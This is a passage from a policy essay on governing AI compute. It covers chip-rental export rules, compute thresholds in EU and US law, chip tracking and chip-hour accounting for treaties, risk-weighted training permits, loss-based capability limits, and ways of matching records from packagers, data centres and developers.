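The rule was also costly before BIS had decided many, if any, applications under it. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of that is the Chinese rental business the rule was meant to stop, but some probably belongs to customers with no connection to China. China's Commerce Ministry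 has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

The case for closing the rental gap is stronger than the case for this way of closing it. Without some limit on rental, the ban on selling chips to China mainly affects where Chinese developers do their computing. A threshold on cluster size also leaves small customers alone, unlike a complete ban. It is more doubtful that the disruption in Southeast Asia was necessary, because it comes largely from the separate requirement for the five countries, which applies even to buyers with no Chinese customers.

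### A port and a network connection

A government can charge for fuel at its border because the carbon crosses the border inside the fuel. Fuel enters a country at only a few places, and officials know how much there is and how much carbon it contains.

Goods made with fuel are much harder to charge for. Weisbach and Kortum give the example of a shipload of cars arriving in Los Angeles, with parts made in many countries by factories that ran on different fuels. Customs agents can't work out how much carbon dioxide those factories released. Proposals for charges on imported goods therefore cover a few raw materials, such as steel, and assume a standard amount of emissions for each. A foreign steelmaker could avoid the charge by selling finished products instead of steel, or by using clean energy for its American orders and coal for the rest. Even in models that ignore these tricks, such charges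 eliminate only about a third of leakage.

Rented computing is more like the cars than the fuel. Customs officers in Malaysia can count the chips when they arrive, but the results leave as data. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at one byte each, makes a 100-gigabyte file, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The file is the same size whether the training took 10^24 operations or 10^26. An answer to a user's question may be only a few kilobytes, even if the model computed for an hour to produce it. So even an official who could read every byte crossing the border would not know how much computing another country had supplied.

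Computing is easier to check than the cars in one respect, because a large training run usually takes place in one data center or a few linked ones, whereas the emissions from making a car come from hundreds of factories. The operator knows which customer rented the chips and for how many hours, because it bills on that basis.

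## Adding duties at data centers and training runs

A developer who rents chips from a data center knows what the computation was for and what the finished model can do, which the operator's bill does not show. To learn what either of them knows, a government has to place a duty on the operator or the developer, in addition to any duty on fabs and packagers.

### What operators and developers know

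In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of supervising AI hardware by how close they are to working. Billing records are among the most practical. Cloud companies already log the type of chip, the power it draws, the traffic between machines and the number of chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). But each company sees only its own customers, and these records don't cover developers who own their chips.

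Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim for operators to add up each customer's chip-hours and give a warning at some fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A threshold of 10^25 operations is about 7 million chip-hours on H100s at 40 percent utilization, so an operator could set the warning at half that, 3.5 million. A customer who rented 2.4 million chip-hours from each of three operators would pass the threshold without setting off a warning. Someone would have to combine the operators' records to detect this.

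A bill also doesn't show what the chips were computing. Researchers have built software that infers this from power use, network traffic and chip activity, and it has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most of its flags could be false alarms if training runs are rare. Suppose an operator handles 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of each kind. It would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

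Counting operations on the chip itself would give better evidence. H100s already have counters that do this, but Nvidia built them for debugging and they are not secure against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure versions, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread.

Only the developer can show a regulator the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company.

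It is unclear how much of this the public would learn. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. A law could avoid this conflict by giving a regulator the right to see such evidence and a duty to keep it confidential.

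### Duties that begin at a compute threshold

The best-known legal duties on AI developers begin at a fixed amount of training compute, which in the European Union is 10^25 operations. A developer whose model passes that threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The developer can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, the AI Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

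California and New York chose a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, counts later fine-tuning toward the total. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and it gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, allows 72 hours.

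The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, also required companies to report data center clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had fast internal networks. At 16-bit precision, that is about 100,000 H100s. Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can run this kind of reporting, although nobody learned how accurate reports from a company that wanted to cheat would be.

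Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but they regulate the compute used to train it because that is known earlier. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that people often discover a model's abilities only after its developer has trained or even released it. By then someone may have misused or stolen it. A developer plans its compute long before the run starts, so a compute threshold gives the government advance notice. The threshold also affects very few developers, because only a few companies can carry out runs that large, and they do so once or twice a year.

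Belfield would gradually add duties to that notice. Developers would first assess the risks of a planned run, and might eventually need a regulator's approval, as companies do for rocket launches. Auditors would receive anonymized reports on how the largest data centers use their chips, and regulators could decide whether a high-risk model may be released. A company that refused to take part could not accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, so restricted access to chips would be the penalty for breaking a rule about training runs.

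For now, regulators mostly have to trust the developer's own figure for training compute. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical way to check that figure or to find out whether a developer had left out a training run.

### Raising or lowering the threshold

The EU's threshold was out of date almost from the start. Belfield puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a model from 2023 already exceeded the threshold when the AI Act became law in 2024. Grok 4's training compute was 50 times the threshold.

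Experts disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 operations and review it regularly. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, worry that better algorithms will let developers build dangerous models with less and less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

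Both can be right, because they are trying to catch different models. Suppose a threshold of 10^26 operations matches today's largest training runs. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they will reach 2.5 × 10^27 operations in two years, and a government interested only in the most capable models should raise the threshold to about that level. But if algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year, a developer could by then match today's best model with 10^24 operations. A government worried about that level of ability should lower the threshold to 10^24, which is 1/2,500 of the first government's threshold.

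The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without the approval of the full Parliament, but the Act has no formula for when or by how much to change it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest basing changes on broad tests of model ability. If a developer matched the scores of the best model trained with 10^26 operations using only 4 × 10^25, the regulator could lower the threshold by the same proportion. They would not replace the threshold with these tests, because tests can detect only the dangers that somebody thought to look for.

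A moving threshold would still miss some capable models, because a developer can improve a model without a large training run, either by distilling a stronger one or by letting the model compute for longer on each answer.

### Watching data centers or tracking chips

A government's choice between monitoring data centers and tracking chips from the factory should depend on who might cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors tracking chips for a treaty between rivals such as the United States and China, but not necessarily for one country regulating its own companies.

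A national government has much better ways to power a hidden data center than a company does. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to produce tens of megawatts or more, enough to power several clusters of 5,000 H100s. A treaty that required each country to declare every large data center would also cover buildings that run classified networks, which neither side would want foreign inspectors to enter. The inspectors would be looking for AI chips anyway, so it may be simpler to track the chips from the start.

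Tracking would begin with a count of existing chips, through declarations and inspections. Inspectors would then follow new chips from the factory and use cameras or other equipment to make sure none left the declared sites. In the plan *The Closing Window* describes, only monitored data centers would receive new chips.

Inside one country, the government can rely on ordinary law, and an AI company has employees who may report a violation. The company is also less able to defeat technical safeguards than a foreign intelligence service. For example, some chips built for inference are hard to use for training because they lack the necessary operations. According to *Mechanisms*, a highly skilled adversary could probably work around this limit, but such chips could still be very useful for domestic rules.

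Monitoring domestic data centers does not cover a developer that trains a model on rented chips abroad. The government can reach that developer by placing the duty on the developer itself, wherever its chips are. This works only if the developer has its headquarters in the country or does enough business there to fear a penalty.

#### Accounting for every chip-hour

Tracking shows where the chips are but not what they are computing, so a treaty that bans large training runs also needs a way to check how the chips are used. *Mechanisms* proposes that each data center keep a register of its work. Inspectors would verify parts of the register, perhaps by rerunning some of the computations on machines that both sides trust. The data center would then have to show that the unverified hours were too few for a forbidden run.

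A data center with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors verify 6.5 million of them, 700,000 remain unverified. At 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, those hours allow about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's 10^25-operation threshold. At the chips' full 8-bit speed, they allow about 5 × 10^24. The inspectors can therefore be confident that this site did not complete a 10^25-operation run by itself that month.

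Ten such sites could have done it together, at 40 percent utilization, by pooling their unverified hours. One way to prevent this is to limit the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. An answer to a user is a few kilobytes and would get through easily, but chips training a large model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights, which can add up to many gigabytes each time. The data center could still sell text inference but would be poorly suited to running part of a large training run. Better methods of training across distant sites could weaken this limit because they exchange updates less often.

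### Permits weighted by risk

Joel Christoph's permits, from a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, borrow directly from carbon markets but put the duty on training runs. In Christoph's scheme, a regulator decides which runs are high-stakes, using compute and other signs of capability. It caps the total compute for those runs over some period, and developers obtain permits that they can trade. Independent evaluators give each developer a multiplier based on its safeguards and the risk of misuse:

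**permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier**

Suppose one permit covers 10^24 operations and costs $500,000, and two developers each plan a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. The first has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 160 permits, for $80 million. The second has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 300 permits, for $150 million. The second developer could save $70 million by matching the first one's safeguards, which is a serious incentive because the computation for each run costs about $280 million at $2 per chip-hour.

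However, the cap is looser than it looks because it limits compute after weighting. With 1,000 permits in circulation, developers with a multiplier of 0.8 could use 25 percent more compute than developers with a multiplier of 1. This is reasonable if the evaluators are right about the safeguards, but if they are too generous, the cap fails even though everyone follows the rules.

Trading is also riskier for compute than for carbon, where only total emissions matter. A thousand permits could cover ten runs of 10^26 operations or one run of 10^27, and the one large run might produce a model far more capable than any of the ten. A government worried about one very dangerous model would have to add a limit on the size of each run that developers could not raise by buying more permits.

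Christoph would enforce the permits through random audits and rising penalties instead of watching every run. If auditors caught one violation in ten, the penalty for skipping $150 million of permits would have to exceed $1.5 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average.

Christoph concedes that it would be hard to define a high-stakes run, to stop developers from splitting their work to stay below the threshold, and to keep governments from using the system to spy on private research. Carbon markets also took years to get right. The EU issued too many permits at first, and prices crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 percent, though other climate policies contributed. Christoph concludes that imperfect pricing is better than none. That is a good argument for harms that build up gradually, because regulators can tighten a loose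 cap later, but it is much weaker for a model that could do severe damage before they correct the cap.

### Limiting what a model can do

Some AI companies now propose to limit capability itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on a series of limits and would cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. As a first step, Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores.

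To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

**loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)**

**perplexity = e^loss**

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. This small drop accompanied a large gain in ability, so a limit would have to be precise to two or three decimal places.

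The great advantage of a loss threshold over a compute threshold is that developers can't avoid it by using better algorithms. If a developer reaches a loss of 0.76 with a tenth of the compute, its model still has a loss of 0.76. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

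#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees serious problems with using it as a limit. Loss measures a model after pre-training, so it does not capture what reinforcement learning adds.

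A limit on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o1 as the same model. According to the Rupture Brief, Kaplan gives both a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan also warns that developers who had reached the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A tax on only one fuel creates a similar problem, because people switch to an untaxed fuel.

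The two companies' scores are not comparable either, since each tests its models on its own private code. A common text would not completely solve this, because models divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a text into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 1.0 per token, its total loss is 1,000. If another splits the same text into 800 tokens with an average loss of 1.2, its total loss is 960, so it predicted the text better despite its worse average. A law would therefore have to specify the total loss on a given text, and an outside body would have to keep that text secret so that developers couldn't train on it.

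Neither company's proposal is a legal duty yet. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply includes evaluators inside the companies. Kaplan's objections are strong enough that loss should not be the only limit, but a regulator could combine a loss limit with tests of the finished model. A developer that kept its loss above the limit but made large gains through reinforcement learning would then fail the tests.

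All of this has to happen at the developer. A fab cannot measure loss, and a data center operator could measure it only with access to its customer's model.

### Refunds for harmless use

A government that charges for chips upstream may want to refund some of the money when people use the chips harmlessly. Carbon pricing has an equivalent in the refund for oil that becomes asphalt. At a tax of $50 a ton, an oil producer pays $5,000 on crude that contains 100 tons of carbon dioxide. If a refinery turns part of that crude into asphalt that holds 4 tons, the government can refund $200. Officials can check the claim by weighing the asphalt.

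A weather service could get a refund on a chip tax in much the same way. If the tax is about 3.3 cents an hour over the chip's life, 3,000 hours of forecasting would qualify for a refund of about $100. The refund has to be based on hours of forecasting rather than on the chip itself, because the owner can change what the chip does. The data center's bills would show the hours, but an inspector would also need some evidence of what the weather service ran.

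#### Credits for reductions that never happened

Rewarding a safeguard is harder than refunding a harmless use, because the government has to estimate how much harm there would have been without the safeguard. The last term in Mansur's formula covers this problem for carbon credits, also called offsets. The regulator has to guess how much a firm would have emitted without the credit, while the firm already knows.

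Suppose the carbon price is $50 a ton and a firm can install equipment for $3,000. The regulator believes the equipment will cut emissions by 100 tons, but it will actually cut them by 40.

| | What the regulator credits | What really happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | 100 tons | 40 tons |
| Value at $50 a ton | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of the equipment | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Result | The firm gains $2,000 | Society loses $1,000 |

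The firm joins because it makes a profit. With an accurate estimate, it would have received only $2,000 in credits and stayed out.

If the firm can sell its credits to companies under a cap, those companies can emit 100 tons more while the firm emits only 40 tons less. Total emissions rise by 60 tons, which does $3,000 of damage. Mansur's formula adds this to the first loss of $1,000, for a total of $4,000. But the formula leaves out what the capped companies save by not cutting those 60 tons, which is about $3,000 at $50 a ton. Counting that saving would bring the loss back to about $1,000. Under either calculation, the equipment causes a net loss, and the country emits more than its cap was meant to allow.

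Regulators can also credit too small a reduction. If the equipment would cut 100 tons but the regulator credits only 40, the firm would receive $2,000 for something that costs $3,000. It stays out, and society misses a reduction worth $5,000.

These mistakes don't cancel out, even if the regulator is right on average. Suppose two firms could each cut 70 tons for $3,000, and the regulator credits one with 100 tons and the other with 40. The average is correct, but only the first firm joins, so the regulator hands out 100 credits for 70 tons of real reductions.

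This problem would probably be worse for AI safeguard credits than for carbon offsets. A developer might claim that its screening system prevented 100 serious misuses when it prevented 40, and nobody could observe what would have happened without the system. The developers most eager to join would be those whose safeguards the regulator had overestimated. A government could avoid part of the problem by rewarding test results instead of prevented harm. Outside testers could try 1,000 dangerous requests and record how many the model answered. Under Christoph's scheme, a developer whose model answered fewer would get a lower risk multiplier. Developers could still prepare for the test, so the testers would have to keep changing the requests.

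### Matching the records of two stages

A duty at two stages lets the government compare reports from companies that have little reason to tell the same lie. Belfield wants inspectors to check data centers' usage reports, and also proposes a registry that gives every advanced chip its own identification number. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar global registry.

For one country's new chips, an annual comparison might look like this:

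| Record | H100s |
|---|---|
| Packagers report shipping to the country | 100,000 |
| Exporters report sending abroad again | −8,000 |
| Owners report scrapping | −2,000 |
| Chips that should be in the country | 90,000 |
| Data centers declare | 84,000 |
| Missing | 6,000 |

A gap of under 7 percent is too large for a regulator of training runs, even if an accountant might accept it. At 40 percent utilization, the 6,000 missing H100s could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about seven weeks. The chips may just be in a warehouse, and identification numbers would help inspectors check by letting them ask each chip's last recorded owner. The numbers would also show when two data centers had declared the same chip, which could otherwise hide a missing chip by making the totals match.

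The inspector can next compare the data center's bills with the developer's report. If the bills show that the developer used 70 million chip-hours, and the developer reports a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations, the implied utilization is only about 16 percent. That is low for a large pre-training run but not impossible, and some of the hours may have gone to experiments. The inspector would have a reason to ask for the logs, but not proof of a violation.

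Google can't provide this second check in the usual way, because it is both the operator and the developer. An outside auditor would have to examine its internal records. The first check still works, since other companies make and package the chips.

Records like these miss chips that companies bought before the registry began or smuggled past it. Those chips appear in neither column, so the totals could match while a hidden cluster kept running.

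### Charging only once

Having two stages report does little harm beyond the extra paperwork, but charging both in full would create the double payment that Germany's fuel system has to avoid. Mansur objects that double payment wastes money. If a refinery and a power plant that buys its fuel oil are both charged $50 per ton of emissions, the plant faces up to $100 for every ton. It might then spend $90 to avoid a ton when another company could have avoided one for $40.

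The simplest solution for AI is to have packagers report the chips and data center operators pay a tax on chip-hours. If a government also wants to tax packagers, perhaps because it expects some data centers to hide, it can let operators deduct the tax already paid on each chip. An operator that owed 5 cents per chip-hour and could prove that the packager had paid the equivalent of 3 cents would owe the remaining 2. An operator with smuggled chips would have no proof and would owe the full 5 cents, so the deduction would also encourage operators to buy reported chips.

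Mansur recommends letting companies at different stages trade carbon permits, because a ton of carbon is the same at a refinery as at a power plant. Chips and training runs have no fixed exchange rate. An H100 that works 30,000 hours at 40 percent utilization performs about 4 × 10^22 operations, so a permit for a run of 10^26 operations would equal permits for about 2,300 chips. But a chip that works half as many hours would count for half as much, and nobody knows in advance how long a chip will last. Separate limits on chips and on runs would be less flexible but much harder to game.

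### A stage for each aim

The best place for the main duty depends on whether the government wants to price AI use, limit total compute or control particular training runs. Each aim also requires some supporting duties at another stage.

| Aim | Main duty | Supporting duty | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a price on AI use | Data center operators pay for each chip-hour | Developers submit to outside tests that can lower the rate | Operators already meter use, while a tax on chips charges busy and idle chips the same. Only developers can show how good their safeguards are. |
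| Limit total compute | Packagers report every AI chip and stay within a production limit | Data center operators register the chips they already have | Few companies package AI chips, and each chip is easiest to count when it is new. The installed stock would otherwise escape the limit. |
| Stop or license particular training runs | Developers get approval before a large run and let evaluators test the model | Data center operators check customers and hours, and packagers' records help inspectors find hidden clusters | Only developers know what they plan to train. Operators can catch a run that a developer fails to declare, and between rival governments the chip records matter most. |
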